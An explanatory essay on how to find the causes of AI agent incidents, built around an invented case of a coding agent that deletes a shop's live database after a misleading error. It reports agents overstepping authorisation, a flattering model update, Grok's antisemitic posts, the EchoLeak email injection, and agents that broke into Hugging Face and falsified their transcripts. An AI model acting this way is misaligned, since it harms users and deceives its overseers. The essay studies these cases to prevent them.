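# What counts as evidence in root-cause analysis of AI agent incidents

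## What can cause an AI agent to misbehave

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading their results. People use agents to write and run software, manage files and operate online accounts, so an agent's mistakes can do real damage. An incident is an event in which an agent's behaviour caused harm or plainly could have, though some legal definitions, including the EU AI Act's, exclude near misses. Root-cause analysis means finding out why an incident happened in enough depth to prevent the next one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis of a single incident as reconstructing what happened and why. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation and other transport, where investigators have argued for decades over what can count as a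 cause.

The running example is an invented case. A small online shop keeps a live database, which holds customer orders and dates from 2019, and a newer test copy that nobody has touched for months. An engineer tells a coding agent to "clear out the old database so the migration can run" (a migration moves data into a new structure). The agent starts the migration. The migration tool loses its network connection but returns the error "target is a stale copy, drop and recreate". The agent has a credential with full rights over both databases, and it deletes the live one.

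### One turn of the agent's loop

The deletion took only a few passes through a loop that agents of this kind share. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. First, the scaffold, which is the software around the model, assembles one long input. For Codex, that input contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, the current working folder and, at the end, the user's request. The written instructions in this input, whether from the developer, the operator or the user, make up the prompt.

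The model then generates an output from the input, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It uses its weights, the numbers fixed by training, to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The finished output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to run a tool. If it is a request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the input and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one turn. The tool's result depends on the environment, which consists of the systems, data, people and other agents that the agent encounters while it works.

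In the shop's case, the first pass produced a command to start the migration. The second pass, whose input included the misleading error, produced the command to delete. Bolin notes that in Codex the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, so a bad tool result stays in the input until the run ends or the input exceeds a set length and Codex replaces the input with a condensed version.

A cause can therefore lie in the weights, prompt, scaffold or environment. Chance also affects what the agent does, because the software draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. With everything else the same, one run may end in a deletion and the next in a question to the engineer. An investigator who reruns the shop's task once and sees no deletion has therefore learned very little.

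### Four places to look

The shop's logs could support a plausible case against each part of the system, including the model's weights. Training may have made the model inclined to act where a more cautious one would ask which database the engineer meant. Models do differ in this respect. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents and six underlying models on 500 benign scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. They counted how often the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as deleting the only copy of a set of passwords during a tidy-up. Within one agent product, changing the model changed that rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

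It is just as easy to suspect the prompt. "The old database" could mean either of two databases, and nothing in the prompt marked the live one as off limits. Qu and colleagues tested this kind of omission with pairs of prompts that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had consented to. The agent Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios with the block and 17.1% without it.

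The scaffold supplied the credential. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most current agents receive a tool's full set of permissions rather than the minimum for the job, so the shop's arrangement would be ordinary. The scaffold could also have paused for confirmation before any deletion. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the choice of agent product had the largest effect. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the product around it, and OpenHands, the product that stops to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates. But agent products differ in their standing instructions as well as their permission rules, so this comparison separates the scaffold's effect from the prompt's less cleanly than the paired prompts isolate the effect of the consent text.

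An agent's success depends on its scaffold as well as its model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers rebuilt the commands and feedback the model works with. The paper concludes that a benchmark score cannot be attributed to the weights alone when a new interface changes what the same class of model can do. The same reasoning applies to failures.

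Finally, the error message from the environment was false. If it had reported a lost connection, the agent might have tried again. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists other ways tools contribute to incidents: a tool may be unavailable, may hide its logs from the agent, or may contain an attacker's instructions in its description.

Real incidents tend to have causes in more than one place. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. Forwarded content made the general instruction more salient, and the agent installed the tool without waiting for authorisation. The prompt contained the conflicting instructions, the trigger came from the environment, and nothing in the software enforced which instruction took priority.

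The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts the system prompt as part of the scaffold, since both are fixed material around the weights. Ezell and colleagues instead group training, system prompt and scaffold as system factors, and the task, the tools and the available information as contextual factors. They add a third category, cognitive errors, for visible failures to observe, understand, decide or execute. Under their scheme, the shop's broad credential is a contextual factor and the agent's misreading of "old" is a cognitive error. The misreading is the cause closest to the harm, but it is itself a product of the other factors. When a factor fits two categories, they advise analysts to choose the one that best points to a remedy.

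### The but-for test

Calling a factor a cause means claiming that it made a difference. The usual check is the but-for test: would the harm have happened without that factor? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American law, and safety investigators use it too. For an agent, the answer is a probability, which investigators can estimate by replaying the incident.

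The shop incident has several causes under the but-for test. The live database would probably have survived if the engineer had named the test copy, if the credential had covered only the test copy, if the error message had been accurate, or if the model had been one that asks first. Each of these four causes was necessary for the loss, and they were sufficient only together, which is the most common pattern in law too. So showing that the prompt was a but-for cause does not rule out the weights as another.

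The test can also miss a real cause. In the legal scholar Tony Honoré's standard example, two huntsmen independently shoot and kill a third person at the same moment. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so under the test neither shot counts as a cause. The same problem would arise if a faulty nightly script had deleted the shop's live database in the same second as the agent. Another legal scholar, Richard Wright, proposed asking instead whether a factor was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Under his test both shots count as causes, but the question is more complicated.

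The counterfactual test also counts trivial factors as causes, such as an engineer not going to lunch early, if doing so would have prevented a database from being deleted. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), a government body that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, avoids this problem by counting only factors that raise the risk of an accident (*Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, 2008). For example, if a train hits a bus at a level crossing because its driver clocked in ten minutes late, the lateness did not contribute to the collision in any sense useful for safety.

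Investigators also sort causes by their distance from the harm. The proximate cause is the event or condition that immediately preceded the harm and produced it. In the shop, this was the delete command. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or more severe. A root cause is a contributing factor far enough back that correcting it would prevent a whole class of incidents. If the shop routinely gives every agent a full-rights credential, that practice is a root cause, but the wording of one request is not. An incident can have several root causes.

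Organizations and professions use causal terms differently. NASA reserves "contributing factor" for things whose removal would not by itself have prevented the outcome. Lawyers ask separately whether a factual cause is close enough to the harm to support liability, and if it is, they call it a "proximate cause". The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reproduces NASA's definitions but avoids the word "cause". It also declines to rank contributing factors, partly because readers take a ranking as a measure of blame.

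Findings become less certain as investigators trace causes further back from an accident. The ATSB judges each link of a causal chain separately. For example, it asks whether a shift roster probably caused a ship's officer's fatigue, and then whether the fatigue probably caused the officer's error. If each link is 67% likely, the likelihood that the roster led to the error may be as low as 45% (0.67 × 0.67). This method lets investigators identify organisational habits that they often could not prove by testing them directly against the accident. Readers who take such a finding as a direct claim about the accident will overestimate its certainty.

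### What happened, what caused it, and who is responsible

Incident reports mix up what happened, why it happened, and who is at fault. For example, "The agent deleted the live database" describes an event, but many readers will take it as an explanation of the cause, and some will take it as a finding of fault.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show that the cause of an incident can remain unclear even when the events are known. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the information an outsider would need to establish why the agent complied. It is therefore unclear whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

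Responsibility also depends on non-causal considerations, such as what a person could have foreseen and what standard of care applied. The engineer's wording may pass the but-for test even if the engineer did nothing blameworthy. Transport investigators learned to separate cause from responsibility under some pressure. In 1983 an Australian tribunal criticised the ATSB's predecessor for listing a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident and omitting other contributing factors. In the United States, parties to air-crash lawsuits use the official finding of "probable cause" as a guide to liability, according to a RAND study quoted by the ATSB. Companies that investigate their own agents have a similar stake in the findings, because the model's developer is responsible for a fault in the weights and the customer for a fault in the credential.

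### Why the location matters

The shop can narrow its credential in an afternoon. This protects the shop from this agent and any other, but it doesn't protect the model's other users. A disposition in the weights is present in every deployment of the model. Deployers can limit its effects with permissions and confirmation steps, but removing it takes further training. If the shop fixes the credential and closes the case, a disposition to delete before asking may go unnoticed until another deployer gives the model a broad credential.

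The same misbehaviour can come from an agent's scaffold or from its model's weights, so behaviour alone does not show where the cause lies. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small open models a deliberately simple office task. Three of the models kept asking a question that the user had already answered, in 45–67% of episodes. They stopped once the scaffold showed the agent its own previous question, although the repetition had looked like a defect in the models. When the researchers later fine-tuned a model on corrected examples to fix a different fault, the repeated questions returned, this time because of the weights.

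The fault that differed was a habit of asking for clarification when the request was already clear. Adding an instruction to the system prompt, the obvious easy remedy, increased the simulated overseer's work, while an intervention on the model's internal activity removed most of it. These are small models in a toy setting, and the rates will not carry over to commercial agents. The case does establish that one visible symptom can have two causes that need different fixes. Zavattari and colleagues recommend trying easy changes to the scaffold before examining the model's internals.

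### How strong the support must be

An evidence standard sets how strong the support must be before an investigator may assert a causal claim. The ATSB distinguishes the standard of proof from the standard of evidence. The standard of proof is a threshold of likelihood. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* requires that a factor "probably" contributed, meaning a likelihood of 66% or more, which is stricter than the civil courts' balance of probabilities and looser than the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". The standard of evidence concerns the amount, reliability and consistency of the material behind the estimate.

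A high probability based on little evidence is not enough to establish a cause. If 51% of failures in a type of engine come from one manufacturing fault, the ATSB reasons, investigators cannot conclude from that figure alone that the next failure had the same origin. They also need evidence linking the fault to that particular engine. Similarly, Qu and colleagues' percentages give good reason to suspect missing scope instructions in the shop's case, but they cannot establish what caused this deletion. Expert opinion is not enough either. After an air crash at Lockhart River in Queensland, the ATSB thought that many experts might consider poor crew coordination a likely factor, but it had no cockpit voice recording and did not list poor coordination as a factor.

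The strength of evidence required can also depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong finding would be. Australian courts follow the principle from *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938) that more serious findings need clearer evidence. The ATSB applies something similar only in extreme cases, such as suspected sabotage. However, an Australian air force inquiry into the health of aircraft maintenance workers rejected scientific and criminal standards of proof because they would have left real hazards officially unproven and weakened its recommendations.

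Suspicion is reason enough for the shop to narrow the credential, because the change does little harm even if the credential was not to blame. Investigators need more than one transcript of one deletion to decide whether the model's weights were at fault. If they wrongly blame the weights, the developer may retrain or withdraw a sound model, and if they miss a real fault, it stays in every deployment.

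## What software postmortems offer and where they fall short

Software companies wrote postmortems long before they had agents, and AI companies now write them when a model misbehaves in public. A postmortem is a written account, after an incident, of what happened, why, and what will change. Much of the public guidance on writing one comes from Google, whose site reliability engineers keep its large online services running. Their handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering*, now has a rewritten edition that covers AI, but its best-known chapters on postmortems predate agents.

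### The parts of a postmortem

A team should decide in advance which events require a postmortem. The list in Google's *Postmortem Culture* includes data loss of any kind, so the deletion of the shop's database would qualify even if the shop restored it from a backup within the hour.

Google's *Example Postmortem* illustrates the parts of a postmortem with an invented failure of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. The timeline records events to the minute. At 14:51 news breaks of a newly discovered sonnet, at 14:53 traffic rises 88-fold, and at 14:54 the servers begin to fail. At 15:18 an engineer finds log entries showing that the servers have run out of file descriptors, the handles a program needs to open files. The engineer then confirms in the code that searching for a word missing from the collection leaks file descriptors. The outage ends at 16:00. The impact section lists 1.21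 billion lost queries.

Google separates the trigger from the root causes. The trigger is the event that set off the failure, in this case the sudden traffic. The root causes are the conditions that let it do harm, here the exceptional load combined with a leak that nobody notices at normal rates. In the shop, the trigger would be the lost network connection, an everyday event, and the root causes would include the full-rights credential. Each corrective action has an owner and a label showing whether it prevents a recurrence, limits the damage or changes a procedure.

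In Google's *Postmortem Culture*, senior engineers review a draft postmortem and ask, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough. A chapter with the same title in the companion workbook analyzes a bad postmortem. Its action items are vague ("improve", "make better"), one of them is to make humans less error-prone, and the team published it four months after the event.

Google also wants postmortems to be blameless. Their writers describe what people did but assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Engineers who fear punishment hide facts that investigators need, so the shop's engineer should be able to admit that "the old database" was ambiguous without risking a reprimand. Google argues that a company cannot "fix" people but can fix the systems around them, so investigators in a blameless postmortem look for faults in systems.

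The workbook describes a real incident that resembles the shop's. Google's automation was taking a rack of servers out of service, a process that erases their disks. The erasure succeeded but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again. The list of machines was now empty because the first run had already dealt with them, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Reinstalling them took two days, although few users noticed. The cause was visible in a few lines of code, which would do the same thing with any empty list.

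### The five whys

Google's template suggests finding root causes with the "five whys", a technique that Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* credits to Taiichi Ohno, who developed it for manufacturing errors. Investigators ask why the failure happened, then why that answer was true, and continue for about five rounds. The shop might produce this chain:

1. Why did the shop lose its orders? The agent deleted the live database.
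2. Why did the agent delete it? An error message described the target as a stale copy and recommended dropping it.
3. Why was the message wrong? The migration tool returns the wrong text when it loses its connection.
4. Why does it do that? Its developers never tested it on a failing network.
5. Why not? Their test system cannot simulate one.

The shop would then ask the developers for better tests and close the case. Every answer may be true, but the second question had at least three other true answers: the broad credential, the ambiguous request and a model that did not ask first. The team bases its next question on the answer it writes down and stops pursuing the others. Following the credential would lead to the shop's own habits, and following the model to its developer's training methods. The technique has no rule for choosing between them, so a team can easily follow the branch it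 knows best or the one that leads to someone else's product.

A team can write down several answers at each level, but the answers then form a tree that grows quickly. The technique also doesn't test any of them. By the ATSB's arithmetic for causal chains, if four links are each 67% likely, the likelihood that the last answer led to the loss may be only 20%.

### The case against a single root cause

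Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, rejected the search for a single root cause. His short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that complex systems always have hidden faults, but that their defences usually stop these from causing serious harm, so a catastrophe needs several faults at once. Cook also warned that hindsight makes warning signs look more obvious to investigators than they were to the people involved. Google's troubleshooting chapter cites the treatise when discussing the limits of looking for a single cause.

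By contrast, US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine the "cause or probable cause" of each accident it investigates. The NTSB usually does so in a sentence or two, followed by contributing factors. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. The finding includes the company's failings, but its format ranks them below the failure of the person nearest the crash.

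Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a different model of accidents in the early 2000s, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Google has adopted it, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain why in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX. They object that Google's postmortems usually explain an outage as a chain of events. Their example, in which a bug and insufficient rate limits took thousands of servers offline, closely matches the workbook's summary of the disk erasure. Whoever writes the postmortem has to choose where such a chain starts. It could be the moment the servers went down, the day someone changed the rate limits, the day the bug entered the code, or the decision to automate the job at all. Looking for a broken link also directs attention to broken parts, but many accidents in complex systems come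 from interactions between parts that all work as designed.

STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system and feedback about its state. After an incident, investigators use a STAMP-based method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to find out why the controls were ineffective. Google has used CAST to analyze an incident in which Google Maps misnamed cities.

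Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the approach with a 2021 outage. A Google program automatically reduced the computing quotas of services that used less than their allowance. For one critical service, it received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota to match. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of the pending cut, which took effect and caused a significant outage. The program worked as designed, and both faults, the wrong figure and the missing notice, were in the feedback.

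The shop's agent likewise had a goal and a means of acting, but false feedback gave it a wrong picture of the system. The engineer was also a controller, and received no feedback between making the request and losing the data. Under STAMP, the shop had been in a "hazard state", a condition in which bad circumstances lead to a loss, since it issued the credential. Evidence from months earlier, such as permission settings and unread alerts, therefore matters as much as the deletion log.

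Falzone and Treynor Sloss report finding hundreds of possible failures in Google's systems, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks. That result supports STPA, the forward-looking version of the method, but they do not compare CAST with ordinary postmortems on the same incidents. Agents are also harder to analyse, because engineers have to infer an agent's model of the system from its inputs and behaviour, whereas they can read a quota program's model in its code.

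### Why teams still name one cause

The argument for naming a cause is that it gets things fixed. A diagram of a dozen interacting conditions doesn't assign anyone a task, which is why Google wants one owner for each postmortem and an owner for every action. Standard labels also let a company count its failures. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, attributes 41% of outages to software, 20% to failures in the development process and 17% to complex system behaviour. Managers can use such figures to decide where to spend money.

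Narrow repairs can also work. Three years after the disk erasure, a similar incident took some servers of the same kind out of use, and the fixes from the first postmortem greatly reduced the damage. Even Falzone and Treynor Sloss accept that adding tests and redundancy helps up to a point.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a team treats the named cause as a decision about what to repair first, as long as outsiders don't take it to be the only cause that mattered.

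### What changed just before?

Engineers in the middle of an outage usually start by asking what changed just before it began. According to Google's troubleshooting chapter, a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. In Google's own sample of outages, new software releases triggered 37% and configuration changes another 31%, so it is reasonable to suspect a recent update even before anyone has examined it. To use this evidence, a company has to log the time of every change and compare the log with the start of the symptoms. It can then reverse the suspect change and see whether the symptoms stop.

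The inference can fail even in ordinary software. In a case from the same chapter, a customer's application became almost ten times slower on a Saturday, days after the last release. A developer noticed that one type of database call had increased at the same time, but the correlation was misleading, because images that did not come from the database had slowed down too. The customer's developers eventually found that a security scanner had set off an old bug and created thousands of unnecessary records, which the application then checked on every request. No release log recorded this change to the data.

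### Four company accounts

In several published accounts, AI companies suspected that a recent change had caused a problem in a model's behaviour. The changes were in different parts of the system, and the strength of the evidence varied.

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about a day. Before launch, its tests had mostly looked good and a small trial with users had been positive, although some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off.

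The timing is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it does not show which part was at fault. OpenAI had combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its "early assessment" was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have directly tested whether they contributed. It is also hard to infer the cause from the emergency fix, because OpenAI edited a prompt to reduce a fault that it traced to training.

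xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". The company's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, was that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, and the explanation followed on July 12. Dataconomy lists some of the instructions that xAI blamed, among them to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

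xAI said that it had identified the harmful lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and testing again. This is stronger evidence than timing, but xAI published no rates from the tests. Its account also leaves the weights unexamined. Many people would follow an instruction to be blunt without praising Hitler, and a different model might have done so too.

The third case involved serving, the hardware and software that compute a model's output from its weights. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, attributes weeks of complaints about Claude to three separate bugs. The first began on August 5 and sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% at its peak. The other two bugs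 appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the other, a change to Anthropic's own code exposed a hidden fault in the compiler for one type of chip.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) reproduces a status notice that dates the first bug from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company announced on September 12 that it had found the root causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. For the compiler fault, the decisive evidence was a small test program that gave wrong results on the affected chips and correct ones on ordinary processors.

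These bugs also weakened an older argument. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to similar complaints by saying that the model file never changes and that every server runs the same software (recorded in Willison, 2024). An unchanged file means the weights are the same, but answers can still get worse if the serving software malfunctions.

The most useful case for agents is more recent. In April 2026 Anthropic explained a decline in Claude Code, its coding agent, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The causes were three changes to the scaffold and its settings:

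| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 | April 20 |

The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but the scaffold cleared it on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose strange tools.

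The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the complaints at first, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from its engineers, who needed over a week to find and confirm it. They identified the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, but Anthropic gave no margin of error, and a search through many tests will sometimes turn up a small drop by chance. The result was ample reason to delete one sentence from a prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the sentence lowered performance.

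Fortune (2026) quoted users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and one who appreciated the postmortem but did not fully trust it. Users could say when they had noticed problems, but only Anthropic had the complete history of changes and experiments to compare those dates with.

### When a model looks for the cause

Engineers increasingly give this kind of investigation to the models. Alex Palcuie, who works at Anthropic on keeping Claude running, described the results at a conference in London in March 2026. On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a rise in server errors and found that the failing requests all contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts, and a further search found about 4,000 accounts created in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

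But Palcuie, in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, also described a repeated failure. Claude's servers store intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. When they lose this store, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Each time Palcuie asked about such a graph, Claude answered that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers, when the lost store had caused the extra load. Palcuie corrected this six or seven times. A standing note could fix this one mistake, but in Palcuie's view Claude would still confuse correlation with cause in other situations. Palcuie added that people struggle with the same distinction, and that a new colleague would probably have accepted Claude's answer.

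The graph fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires an experiment or knowledge of how the system works. AI Productivity reports Palcuie's remark that Claude's postmortems are "an 80 percent story" but readable and convincing, so readers may not notice which part is wrong.

Anthropic has since described a more successful use. *Claude on call* reports that Claude investigates failures in the company's system for building and testing code, and posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The article promotes a product and gives no figure for how often that analysis is correct, though it acknowledges that Claude is not always right the first time. The setup includes a file of lessons from past incidents. Claude wrote one of them, to query the data before theorising, after a human engineer had theorised first.

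### Where the method breaks for agents

Each of the four company accounts concerned a shift in behaviour across many conversations, so investigators could compare behaviour before and after the shift. The shop can't make that comparison because it has only one deletion, and possibly nothing changed before it. Suppose its agent would delete the wrong database in one run out of a thousand. Over a thousand runs, the chance of at least one such deletion is 63%, even if the weights, prompt, scaffold and environment stay the same. An engineer who looked through the change log would probably still find something from the day before the deletion to blame.

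Agents also make the change log longer and harder to interpret. According to the abstract of engineer Vanessa Huerta Granda's QCon San Francisco talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), models, prompts, tools and permissions may all have changed by the time a team has investigated an incident and acted on the findings. The team may then test a system that differs from the one that failed.

Reversing a change is also a weaker test for agents than for ordinary software. Google's disk-erasing code would have failed on every empty list, so one successful run on an empty list after a repair would be good evidence that the repair worked. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, 20 test runs will all be clean 36% of the time even if the repair did nothing. Investigators therefore need to compare failure rates over many replays with and without the change.

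The blameless rule needs adjusting too. It assumes good intentions and sensible decisions, which is fair to the shop's engineer and encourages honest testimony. Assuming the same of the agent would prejudge whether training gave the model a tendency to act recklessly, which is one of the questions under investigation. Google's reason for looking past the individual also fails here, because a developer can retrain a model. Investigators also can't rely on their sense of what a reasonable colleague would have done. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) argues that agents pursue goals in ways people would not expect, and that more capable models will be harder to reason about. Hochstein, a reliability engineer, particularly fears incidents in which agents try to repair a fault and make it worse before any human gets involved.

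Finally, the component under suspicion can offer its own explanation. Google advises teams to include everyone involved in an incident when they write the postmortem, because a single author easily misses contributing factors. The shop could also ask its agent why it deleted the database, and the agent would readily answer. An engineer's recollection can be wrong, but the engineer was there and remembers some of what happened. The agent's answer is new text generated from whatever part of the record the scaffold supplies, and it may sound plausible whether or not it matches what caused the deletion.

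## The record of an incident and how far it can be trusted

Every explanation of the shop's lost orders, including the agent's own account of its actions, depends on what the scaffold saved. The central item is usually the transcript, the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results from one run of an agent. It may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Transcripts are often incomplete, and in one large incident in July 2026 agents falsified parts of theirs.

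### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and list the records that could reveal each kind. They ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. By their definition, an activity log includes the inputs and outputs of every model in the system and every part of the scaffold, such as filters and the code that turns the model's output into tool calls.

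System factors are in place before the agent starts its task. An investigator needs the system prompt, the scaffold's logs, and the developer's list of changes between versions to find them. Contextual factors come from the particular task, so the evidence is the user's request, the material the agent read, and the version, errors and state of each tool. The evidence for cognitive errors is mostly in the model's reasoning and actions, although Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced an action.

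One of their examples is a customer-service agent that looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. The order system limits how many requests it accepts, and when it rejects one, the agent gives generic advice instead. The customer sees only an unhelpful answer, which could also have had other causes. A fault in the scaffold might have cut short a full reply from the order system, or the model might have received the full order history and ignored it.

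These three explanations require different fixes, and the conversation alone is consistent with all of them. The order system's error log would show whether the system refused the request, which would be a contextual factor. If the system did reply, comparing its log with the model's input would show whether the scaffold lost any of the reply, which would be a system factor. If the orders are in the input but the answer doesn't reflect them, the agent made an error of observation.

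Some causes lie outside the logs of the run. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The researchers therefore want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it.

### What a replay needs

In a replay, an investigator reruns the model many times from a chosen point in a transcript to see how often it acts the same way. This requires a more complete record than reading the transcript does, because the investigator has to rebuild the model's input and the conditions under which it ran.

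| What the record must hold | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The replay tests a different model, which may have different tendencies |
| Full assembled input, including standing instructions and the list of tools | The replay may leave out the sentence that caused the behaviour |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is | The failure rate in the replay may differ from the rate at the time |
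| Tool results exactly as the model received them | A misleading message disappears, and its effect with it |
| Permissions and credentials | The investigator cannot tell which actions were open to the agent, or which safeguard should have stopped it |
| Memory, and any summary that replaced older text | The model receives information it did not have, or lacks information it did have |

In the shop's case, the tool results matter most. Many programs would log the failed migration only as "error" with a code number. If an investigator replayed the run from that log, the words "target is a stale copy, drop and recreate" would be missing. The investigator would see the agent ask a sensible question and conclude that the deletion was a freak event. The shop also needs the migration tool's own log, because the transcript contains only what the tool reported, not what had happened to the network.

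Investigators can easily overlook that an agent was working from a summary. After Codex condenses a long input, the model acts only on the summary. If the summary omitted an engineer's warning, the full conversation log would still contain it, and an investigator who relied on that log would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the warning. A bug in Anthropic's Claude Code that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning could mislead an investigator in the same way. The record therefore has to include the input for each call to the model, or enough information to rebuild it.

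OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, has published conventions for recording the activity of generative AI. They give standard names to items such as the model that a program requested, the model that answered, the temperature and each tool call, so that engineers can read traces from different products in the same way. In their 2025 form, however, the conventions left recording of the messages themselves off by default, because prompts can be long and private. A company could therefore follow the conventions and still lack the messages it would need to replay an incident.

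### Why records go missing

Logs of an agent's work contain whatever its users gave it, including personal data and business secrets, so companies delete them on a schedule. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If the shop had such an agreement, or noticed the missing orders only after two months, the developer's copy of the run would probably be gone.

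Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation starts. They suggest longer periods where an incident is more likely or would do more damage, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. They would also restrict who can opt out of storage. These proposals are reasonable, but with any fixed period, the logs may be deleted before anyone notices the harm.

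Trade secrets limit who may see the surviving records. Developers are reluctant to hand over scaffold code or give outsiders access to model weights. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the full one for investigators, who could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or through a special interface. They add that companies do not know what liability they take on by documenting an incident, which discourages them from keeping thorough records.

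In a case like the shop's, an investigator might also need the cooperation of three parties. The shop owns the database log, the maker of the coding agent may own the scaffold's logs, and only the model's developer knows exactly which version answered and how its servers ran it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigating an incident had far more of this material than outsiders normally get. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they learned in six days on the premises. The incident happened during a test, not a customer's use of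 a product, but the difficulties with the record would arise in either case.

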